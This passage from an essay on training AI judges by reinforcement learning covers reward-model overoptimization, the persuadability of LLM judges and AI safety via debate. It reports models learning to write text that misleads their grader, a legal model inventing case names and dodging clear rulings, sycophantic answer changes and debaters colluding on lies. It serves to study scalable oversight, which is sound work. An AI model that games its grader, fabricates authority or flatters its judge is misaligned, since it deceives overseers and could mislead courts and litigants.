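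The researchers also trained graders on both the gold judge's scores and its written reasoning. With these graders, the gold score rose along with the grader's, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of the resulting models, they consistently found text written to mislead the judge instead of a proper response. The gold judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn about this pattern. The answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

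This result may mean that copying the gold judge's reasoning removed much of the grader error, so the model in training exploited the gold judge's own errors instead. The same could happen with a panel. A developer might ask retired judges to explain their ratings, train the grader on the explanations, and get a model that the judges actually rate highly, partly because of mistakes they share. The particular trick in this experiment wouldn't work on the judges, because they would notice it as soon as they read the output, as the researchers did. The experiment shows that a grader can share mistakes with the evaluator it imitates, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes as gpt-oss-120b.

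A developer can't tell these graders apart by checking how often they agree with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers. Two of the reasoning graders, each with four billion parameters, scored 85.9 and 85.1 on a 100-point measure of agreement, but only the first had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Training a model against that grader led to high gold scores, while training against the other led to the usual collapse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations had already distinguished a grader's accuracy on fixed examples from its effect on the model it trains. A court that approved a grader because it predicted 90% of the panel's past ratings would be relying on its accuracy on fixed examples, which is less informative than its effect on the model.

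### The usual brakes

Developers have several ways to limit overoptimization, most commonly a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked only by ending the optimization sooner. The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

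Another weakness of the penalty is that a small change to a draft's text can greatly change its legal substance. Suppose the starting model omits the appellate decision from one draft in ten, and training makes it omit the decision every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then $\log 10$, about 2.3, the same as for choosing the best of 26 drafts. A penalty loose enough to permit ordinary improvements in style would probably permit this omission too.

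*Early stopping* means saving copies of the model during training and keeping the one from before quality declined. The developer has to consult the panel to find that point. Ten judges could easily read twenty opinions from each of ten saved copies, and the copy they liked best would be free of the worst grader errors. But that copy might also be the best at exploiting the panel's own errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people's approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a developer relying on their ratings would have had no reason to stop.

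A developer can also train several graders and use the lowest of their scores, so that a draft scores well only if every grader scores it highly. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three drafts in the late-filing case.

| Draft | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the suit and discusses the appellate decision | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Allows the suit, with forty irrelevant footnotes | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
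| Allows the suit and omits the appellate decision | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Grader A alone would choose the draft with the footnotes. Ranking drafts by their lowest score from the three graders rules that draft out, because only Grader A has the odd preference for footnotes. But this method selects the draft that omits the decision, because all three graders learned from judges who didn't know about it. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which groups of graders reduced overoptimization, including a paper subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". That research used general-purpose graders, and more overoptimization could remain if every grader learns from the same ten people.

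Another way to slow overoptimization is to periodically collect fresh panel ratings of the model's latest drafts and retrain the grader on them. If the panel objects to the forty footnotes, the retrained grader will score them lower. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Going from eight rounds to sixteen therefore helps only as much as going from one to two, but takes eight more sessions with the panel instead of one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. With each round, the grader also learns more about which omissions the panel fails to notice.

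*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known tricks a model will exploit when it trains against a particular grader, so that practitioners can screen graders before training. For a legal grader, a developer could take sound opinions, delete the controlling authority or change a date, and check whether the score falls. This test would also expose the panel's errors, because it relies on a known defect rather than the panel's ratings, but it would cover only the kinds of defects the developer thought to plant.

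### What do model graders like in legal arguments?

A grader built from a general-purpose language model already has preferences before it receives the panel's ratings. The best evidence about those preferences in law comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), by Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin. They tested AI models as judges between opposing advocates in 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

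Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments for both sides of every case. For each trial, the researchers randomly picked a case and an argument for each side, written by different advocates, and presented the two arguments in random order. They gave the same materials to 20 judges (some were the same model with different reasoning settings), for 24,000 trials in all. Because each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, a judge that decided only on the merits of the case would side with each advocate about half the time.

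The table shows seven of the judges. The second column averages over all pairings of advocates, and the third gives the most lopsided pairing. The fourth shows how often the winner changed in trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. For the last column, the judge first decided the case from the facts alone and then, in a separate prompt, read an unanswered argument for the other side.

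| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Most lopsided pairing | Winner changed with order | Answer changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
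| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The last two columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced it. All figures come from trials in which the advocates hadn't seen the arguments from the real case. For judges with several reasoning settings, the table uses the highest, except for GPT-5 nano, which is shown at its lowest.

Across all 20 judges and both versions of the experiment, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. (The paper's text and Scottish Legal News' *Study* give 71% as the upper figure, but the paper's table implies 70%.) These averages slightly overstate the stronger advocate's advantage, because the measure counts whichever advocate won more often in a pairing as the stronger one. Even a judge who tossed a coin would score about 54% with 100 trials per pairing. The effects were still statistically significant for every judge.

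A low figure isn't always good. GPT-5 nano seemed the least open to persuasion when given both sides, but it changed its decision in 58% of cases when the parties switched places, and a one-sided argument changed its answer 82% of the time. It probably couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one. One-sided arguments changed the large commercial models' answers in 7% to 19% of trials, compared with 74% to 93% for the large open-weight models.

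The one-sided trials are the closest to grading an opinion, since a draft opinion is also an argument for one result with no reply. They suggest that a developer should choose a strong commercial model as the grader, but the wording of the request still matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% of trials when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision, compared with 11% when it did not. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy.

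For comparison with the AI judges, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. So the AI judges were responding to something these readers didn't value, and that kind of difference produces grader error. Two graduates are a very small sample, and retired judges might agree with each other more often.

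On average across the 20 AI judges, advocates did better when their main argument relied on the text of the law than when it relied on the law's purpose. A grader with this leaning could teach textualism to an adjudication model even if the panel was evenly split between textualists and purposivists. The judges agreed less about the number of arguments. Gemini 3 Pro sided more often with the advocate who made fewer arguments, and the Qwen models with the one who made more. Two developers with the same panel and different graders might therefore train noticeably different adjudication models.

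Content also affected the preferences. When two copies of the same model argued against each other and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. The study used only hard cases without an accepted answer, so it can't show how often a skilled advocate would persuade an AI judge to make a clear mistake. Suttle points out in the Law Society of Ireland's article that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to persuade than these models, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

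Training a model with a grader that rewards legal-sounding writing can make its answers less accurate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the model's answers grew from 107 words to 193, its citations and jargon increased about elevenfold, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

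After training, the model gave a clear yes or no to only 11% of the questions, down from 90%. The researchers required the answer at the end and cut off every response at 256 tokens, and the trained model usually reached that limit. It may have learned to avoid giving a clear answer, or it may have been cut off before it reached one. It gave only about 35 clear answers after training, of which 66% were right, compared with 56% before training.

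No developer would use so crude a formula, and this was a single training run. A panel would reject an opinion that never reached a ruling, so the failure is an extreme case of grader error. The citations are more worrying. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. All 12 passed an automatic check that they looked like real case names. Some others resembled famous cases with a party's name slightly wrong. A grader that rewards citations and checks only their form would encourage such names, and a judge reading quickly might accept them.

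Correcting a grader's bias toward longer drafts isn't simple either. In 2024 research on training without a separate grader, adding a correction for length didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. Nobody seems to have measured how much higher model graders score legal opinions written in a confident tone.

### How close is current practice?

Researchers have trained several legal models by reinforcement learning since 2025, and none of the published descriptions mentions using experts' persuasiveness ratings as the reward. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) mainly rewards agreement with a known answer. It also gives credit for following the required format, and uses another model to check the response against the standard legal answer.

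Other developers reward form or reasoning. *LegalΔ* (2025) combines a reward for correct formatting with one for information gain, which depends on the model's chain of reasoning. The *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) has the aim closest to Volokh's standard, since its developers used reinforcement learning to make outputs more readable and easier for lawyers to interpret. But the reward it describes for this is also based on correct formatting, not on whether a reader agrees. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes formal verification, in which a model translates law into a form that software can check, and the result of the check determines the model's reward.

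A rubric leaves a grader more discretion than an answer key but less than an open-ended rating. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one version, the model earned a reward only if it predicted the court's final order correctly. In the other, a larger model graded its reasoning against a rubric of legal issues. Training with the rubric produced better reasoning and more accurate predictions of the final order. The improvement in reasoning might partly reflect skill at pleasing the grader, but accuracy on the final orders is an independent check. This suggests that giving a grader a list of issues to look for can improve an adjudication model's rulings as well as its opinions. In the late-filing case, the list would include whether settlement talks pause the deadline.

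Rubrics don't fully prevent overoptimization. Liu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter grader a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request, and the models trained on its grades still overoptimized. Those were general requests, for which a rubric may specify less than a list of the issues in a lawsuit does.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is closer to real adjudication than any of these research models, since it drafts decisions for actual disputes, subject to human review. No public source seems to show that the association trains it on ratings of its awards' persuasiveness. But each time a reviewer approves or changes a draft, the decision is a rating much like the one Volokh describes. A company that kept those records could train a grader on them without convening a panel. If reviewers compare each draft with the parties' documents, their approval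 would be better evidence of correctness than the agreement of a panel that reads only the opinion. If they mostly just read the draft and sign it, the grader would learn which drafts busy reviewers approve without checking them against the documents.

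## How is debate supposed to favour the correct answer?

Panels and graders miss omissions partly because nobody argues against the opinion they read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent to help people supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. A panel member is in a similar position when they have read only the opinion and the adjudication model has read the whole case file.

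### The rules

Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be to choose whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. Both debaters can use the same parameters, which keeps them equally matched, as in the self-play training that produced very strong Go programs.

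Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the previous one, so the debate follows one line of argument out of an enormous number of possible ones. The debaters don't list everything that matters about the two places, and the judge only has to decide who won the argument they did have.

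The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim is true, a model trained to win does best by giving the right answer at the start, because an equally strong opponent would expose a wrong one. After training, the model can answer without a debate, so a developer could train an adjudication model by debate and enter its opinions in an ordinary Henry Test.

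### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true figure is 78,498. Checking this by hand would be tedious, but the debater must also state how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two smaller figures is false too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then has to split that half again. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

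A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If somebody supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a sudoku. An opponent's reply lets the judge settle still harder questions, and so does each additional round. With enough rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

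This theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. A court can use the more modest idea that panel members don't need to master a case file if the debaters can reduce their disagreement to one point that the panel can decide.

### A debate over the late suit

In the late-filing case, one model (the defender) argues for the draft that allows the suit and omits the appellate decision. The other (the challenger) argues for dismissal. With some invented details about the earlier case, the debate might go like this:

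1. The defender presents its opinion, which stresses the plaintiff's good faith and the harmlessness of a two-day delay.
2. The challenger produces the appellate decision and quotes its holding that settlement talks do not pause the deadline.
3. The defender tries to distinguish the decision, meaning to show that it doesn't cover these facts. It points out that the talks in the earlier case failed a month before the deadline, so that plaintiff still had time to sue.
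4. The challenger quotes the paragraph in which the appellate court applied its rule to all settlement talks, whenever they end.
5. The panel decides whether that paragraph covers talks that fail at the last moment.

A retired judge can answer the final question by reading one paragraph, even without having heard of the decision before, but the panel needs to know that the paragraph is real. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about the material they reveal. For example, nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. The organisers would have to let the panel check quotations against a legal database and the trial record. Otherwise the defender could invent a later case that overruled the decision. If the judge only declares a winner, a debater who is already losing has every reason to risk a lie like that, so Irving and colleagues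 suggest graded scores to discourage such gambles.

Every statement in the defender's opinion may be true, which makes the opinion hard to challenge. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described the same difficulty in debates between people. Their rules required the opponent to choose one claim to dispute, so a dishonest debater could mislead with claims that were each true. They changed the rules to let the opponent dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. The challenger in the late-filing case needs that option because the draft's fault is what it leaves out.

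The opponent changes the quantity that training maximizes. Volokh's selection rule searched every draft for every result and took the one with the highest persuasiveness. If $P(o, c)$ is the share of the panel that still agrees with opinion $o$ after reading the reply $c$, a one-reply debate instead selects

$$\max_{r \in R}\ \max_{o \in O_r}\ \min_{c}\ P(o, c).$$

A longer debate adds more alternating steps. In the earlier illustration, the draft that omits the decision persuaded eight of ten panel members, the opinion for dismissal persuaded seven, and a draft that openly struggled with the decision persuaded two. Once a challenger produces the decision, the first draft should do about as badly as the last. A challenger to the opinion for dismissal could dwell on the injuries, which might sway one panel member, but would have no contrary authority to cite. Dismissal would then win by about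 six to two. The law still affects the result only through what the panel knows or what an opponent can show it.

Debate should also reduce the advantage that wrong rulings gained from the search for persuasive drafts in the earlier worked example. Each omission or embellishment gives the opponent something to expose, and training makes the opponent better at finding flaws as well as making the defender better at finding persuasive drafts.

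However, the opponent earns its reward by winning, so it also learns to attack correct opinions. Irving and colleagues concede that training a very capable AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but without an independent measure of honesty, the debaters could collude on a consistent lie. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that models trained by debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

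Debate doesn't remove the shortage of human judgments either, so Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict the judge's verdict and use its predictions to decide most debates. This reintroduces grader error, although the grader would answer a narrower question than whether a whole opinion is persuasive.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The best-known theoretical objection is *obfuscated arguments*. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

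Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and supports this by picking a number $X$ and asserting that there are no such factors below $X$ and none from $X$ up. At least one of those assertions must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and guessing wrong loses the debate.

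A claim for lost profits could work the same way. Suppose an opinion awards a company $90 million on the basis of 200 assumptions about prices, costs and growth, all of which have to be right. The opponent knows the total is absurd because no comparable company has earned a tenth as much, but each assumption looks plausible. If exactly one is false, an opponent who challenges one at random has a 0.5% chance of picking it.

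Rejecting every argument this long would mean rejecting some correct ones, since a correct calculation may need just as many steps. A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct argument contains an error somewhere without saying where, so the judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is correct or flawed. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to side with the honest debater. With 100 independent steps, 99% confidence in each gives only 37% confidence in the conclusion.

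The participants could build such arguments without cryptography for every physics question the researchers were studying. A debater picked a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong, then repeated the process for that claim. Eventually the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false premises to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

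### Attempts to solve the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one solution. One model writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, and a second model looks for a wrong step. The human judges only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

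The guarantee applies only if the model can produce the full human-checkable argument. In the late-filing case, that argument would fit on a page, covering the relevant dates, the length of the deadline, the appellate rule and the absence of any other excuse. In other cases, it could be too long to write even when the model's own reasoning is short. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses this problem. Breaking the argument into parts and examining only some of them makes obfuscation possible again.

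*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits the argument into parts but changes the opponent's role. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

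In the lost-profits case, the estimator could give each of the 200 assumptions a 99.5% chance of being true while still claiming that one of them is false. To earn a large reward, the prover would have to find an assumption whose estimate is badly wrong. Since the prover can't locate the flaw either, it gains almost nothing from having hidden one.

This protection puts an honest prover at a disadvantage, because the estimator can also express a little doubt about each of 200 true assumptions and the prover can't win much back. The protocol therefore guarantees success for a correct argument only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The prover must also be able to answer the subclaims. Incorrect arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, but the estimator's computing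 needs grow very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. The proof's bound contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and some of the researchers later corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability estimates with a simpler rule. The opponent can object that an argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims, and if the objection is right, the other side loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

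Their measure of sensitivity, $\rho$, has a practical meaning. If the conclusion is false, the subclaim that the opponent picks is also false with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. Applying the definition to some common forms of legal argument gives these values:

| Legal argument | ρ | Minimum chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two grounds for dismissal is enough, and both hold | 1 | 100% |
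| A claim fails because one of its five required elements is missing | 1 | 100% |
| A majority of 30 courts supports a reading, with 20 in favour | 4 | 25% |
| A claim succeeds because all five elements are present | 5 | 20% |
| A majority of 30 courts supports a reading, with 16 in favour | 16 | 6% |
| All 200 assumptions behind a damages award are right | 200 | 0.5% |

With 20 of the 30 courts cited, at least five citations, or one in four, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. With 16 cited, one wrong citation is enough.

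Over $d$ levels of debate, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least $\rho^{-d}$. If each claim rests on another 20-to-10 majority and the debate goes three levels down, a single debate might catch a false conclusion only 1 time in 64. About 190 randomly chosen debates, with one human judgment each, would catch it with 95% probability, while a full check would take 27,000 judgments. A developer who ran only one debate per question would be training with a very weak penalty for lying.

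Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and its estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers to questions and no information about how they reach those answers. Further theoretical progress would therefore need an additional assumption about human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover and no opposing debater.

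### How this differs from a courtroom

Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts in court explain disputed subjects to judges and juries who know little about them. But lawyers argue before the judge writes an opinion, so usually nobody has attacked the opinion when the court issues it. The losing side can appeal only afterwards, if it can afford to. In debate training, the challenger attacks the judge's draft, and a successful attack changes how the model writes in later cases where nobody objects.

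Lawyers must also argue for their clients, but Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They hope that two well-trained debaters will often agree. In the late-filing case, both would eventually recommend dismissal. This is efficient when the answer is clear, but if a plaintiff's case is weak and unpopular but correct, it could be that neither debater argues for her.

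Volokh suggests that if AI judges make briefs unnecessary, courts might move towards the European model, in which judges do more to collect and interpret facts. But he also sees a reason to keep briefs, which is that brief-writing software with a different design might raise points about the facts or the law that the AI judge would have missed. Self-play loses this benefit because the two copies of the model, though equally strong, have the same gaps. If the model doesn't know about the appellate decision, neither copy will bring it up. A court system could give the challenger a different design or a better legal database, but it might then lose the even match that debate relies on.

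The theory's way of handling uncertainty fits law less well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting a correct but unstable argument as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when a developer can decline to use an AI's answer. In a lawsuit, rejecting the plaintiff's argument means that the defendant wins. Courts use the burden of proof to determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A debate protocol would have to follow that rule and couldn't automatically count every unstable argument against the side making it.

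*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debate can do harm by revealing too much. In the late-filing case, a challenger could strengthen its argument by quoting confidential offers from the settlement talks.

### Which legal questions meet the conditions?

The conditions are easiest to meet when an opinion contains a specific mistake that somebody can look up, such as an omitted precedent, misquoted testimony or a miscounted deadline. The full argument is then short, the opponent can search for the error, and the final step has an answer that doesn't depend on the panel's preferences. These are also the mistakes that a panel reading a single polished opinion is most likely to miss, so debate could help a good deal even if it worked only on them.

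Longer cases are harder to classify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be stable, because courts combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. Yet the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate used laws and contracts as examples of instability, citing misplaced commas that had cost companies and governments millions. Both descriptions fit some legal questions. A finding that a driver was speeding may still hold without one of its six witnesses, while the meaning of an insurance policy may depend on a single word. The second kind of question is manageable if the argument is short, but the theory helps least with long calculations in which every step matters.

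Many legal tests also don't specify how to combine the answers to smaller questions. A balancing test may require a court to weigh several factors, such as the seriousness of a harm and the cost of preventing it, without agreed weights. The protocol from Li and colleagues requires everyone to accept a rule for combining the subclaims before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles several lines of evidence well when the judge can simply add them up, but may not do so in general. In a balancing test, the choice of weights would often decide the case, and the debaters would end up arguing about the weights.

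A dispute over whether someone acted reasonably may not come down to a final step that a judge can check. Suppose a driver hit a pedestrian in fog at 40 miles per hour. The debaters can settle how far the driver could see and how long the car needed to stop. But whether the remaining risk was reasonable is a question about values, which more evidence won't resolve. In *AI safety via debate*, a debater may argue that a question is too uncertain to answer, but a court has to decide for one side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that without an objective truth, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible or sycophantic arguments.

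Shared bias in the panel causes a related problem. The proofs represent human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers assumed to be correct. They show that debate can reach the conclusion people would reach if they examined every relevant step, but that conclusion is only as good as their judgment of the steps. The 2023 paper allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over repeated judgments, unlike a bias shared by the whole panel. AI systems may learn to exploit such biases, a failure that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking.

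Irving and colleagues discuss a form of this called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or giving more weight to the better ones. A majority vote wouldn't help with the panel of seven textualists and three purposivists, because the majority causes the bias. Both debaters would learn to argue from the text, and neither would gain by defending the purposivists' method.

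Debate could still correct the panel in that example if the legislature had told courts to read the particular statute by its purpose, in an instruction buried in a definitions section. A challenger could point out the instruction, and textualists who had overlooked it would probably follow it. If no such instruction existed, the challenger could not correct the panel this way, and the panel's preferred answer would win.

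## Do debates lead judges to correct answers in experiments?

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the right one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for an answer unopposed. The consultant is normally assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. So is a panel member who reads one opinion in a Henry Test, although consultancy judges can often ask questions.

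The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used AI debaters far weaker than today's best models, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The direction of the results matters more, especially whether judges become more or less accurate as the advocates become more persuasive.

### Judges who could read the text

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had only a short time with the passage, were no more accurate when they read both arguments.

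*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to make the exchange more like a debate than one argument per side. Professional writers wrote the counter-arguments and earned a bonus when a judge chose their side. Sixteen judges, selected for their performance in a trial round, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them. They answered wrongly 20.7% of the time with them and 17.5% without, and otherwise abstained. These differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments.

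The cause may be that both groups saw the quotations the writers had picked out. The single-turn experiment had already found that such quotations improve accuracy. Bad writing probably wasn't to blame, since reviewers gave the arguments an average of more than seven out of ten. Perhaps an advocate helps mainly by pointing to the right paragraph, and adds little by arguing about it afterwards. In the late-filing case, a challenger could have given the panel most of the help it needed just by handing over the appellate decision.

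### Judges who depended on the debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judge couldn't see the passage. Nineteen people from New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debate, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used, and concerned science fiction stories, so judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. Debaters read the whole story and could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

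*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also kept the story hidden from the judge, but replaced the human debaters with language models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 arguments for each turn and submitted the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

| Experiment | Advocates | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
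|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Without an advocate, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time and the AI judge 48%, which is about chance.

The small difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges were correct more often when it did so (87%) than when it defended right ones (74%), so an opponent had little to expose. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

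Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes, about 25 in consultancies and 25 in debates between people. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. The researchers expect the consultancy problem to get worse as advocates become more skilled, and the debate problem to shrink. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only about 8% of the mistakes in each format. Missing evidence was therefore a much more common problem in this sample than rhetoric, which Volokh relies on retired judges to see through.

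In the debates between people, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story before deciding. This is encouraging for lawsuits with long records, because it suggests that two well-informed opponents can find the few passages that matter.

### Making the advocates more persuasive

A developer who trains a model to win debates will keep making it more persuasive, so testing debaters at only one skill level isn't enough. Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. The model that selected arguments hadn't seen the story, so it could judge only how convincing they looked. This way of selecting arguments is close to Volokh's persuasion meter, except that each debater also faces an opponent.

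The researchers ranked the debaters by Elo rating, which estimates skill from wins and losses. When copies of the same debater argued both sides, judges were more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. The more persuasive debaters were especially good at defending correct answers. In consultancy, however, selecting from more drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones, and judges became less accurate.

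Selection doesn't change the model itself, but training does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate copies of itself about hidden stories, and separately trained it as a consultant. The reward was a GPT-4-Turbo judge's confidence in the side the model was defending, so this stage of training needed no answer key.

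The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The consultant also became more persuasive, winning the judge's agreement about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate. Approval also rose without any matching gain in correctness in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Accuracy stayed flat in Arnesen and colleagues' consultancies but fell in Khan and colleagues', possibly because the judges differed. Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues had first trained their judge on human verdicts, partly to make it less agreeable. Consultancy training could therefore do more harm when the panel is more trusting, but even a suspicious panel wouldn't necessarily push the model towards correct rulings.

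The four-point gain from debate training is real but modest, and it was measured on 433 questions of one type. In 2023, an earlier attempt to train debaters did not produce a significant gain.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found weaker effects across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. The researchers didn't train any debaters. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the article, but the trend was much less clear where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Selecting the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive without significantly improving judges' accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign because they regard such selection as a rough substitute for training.

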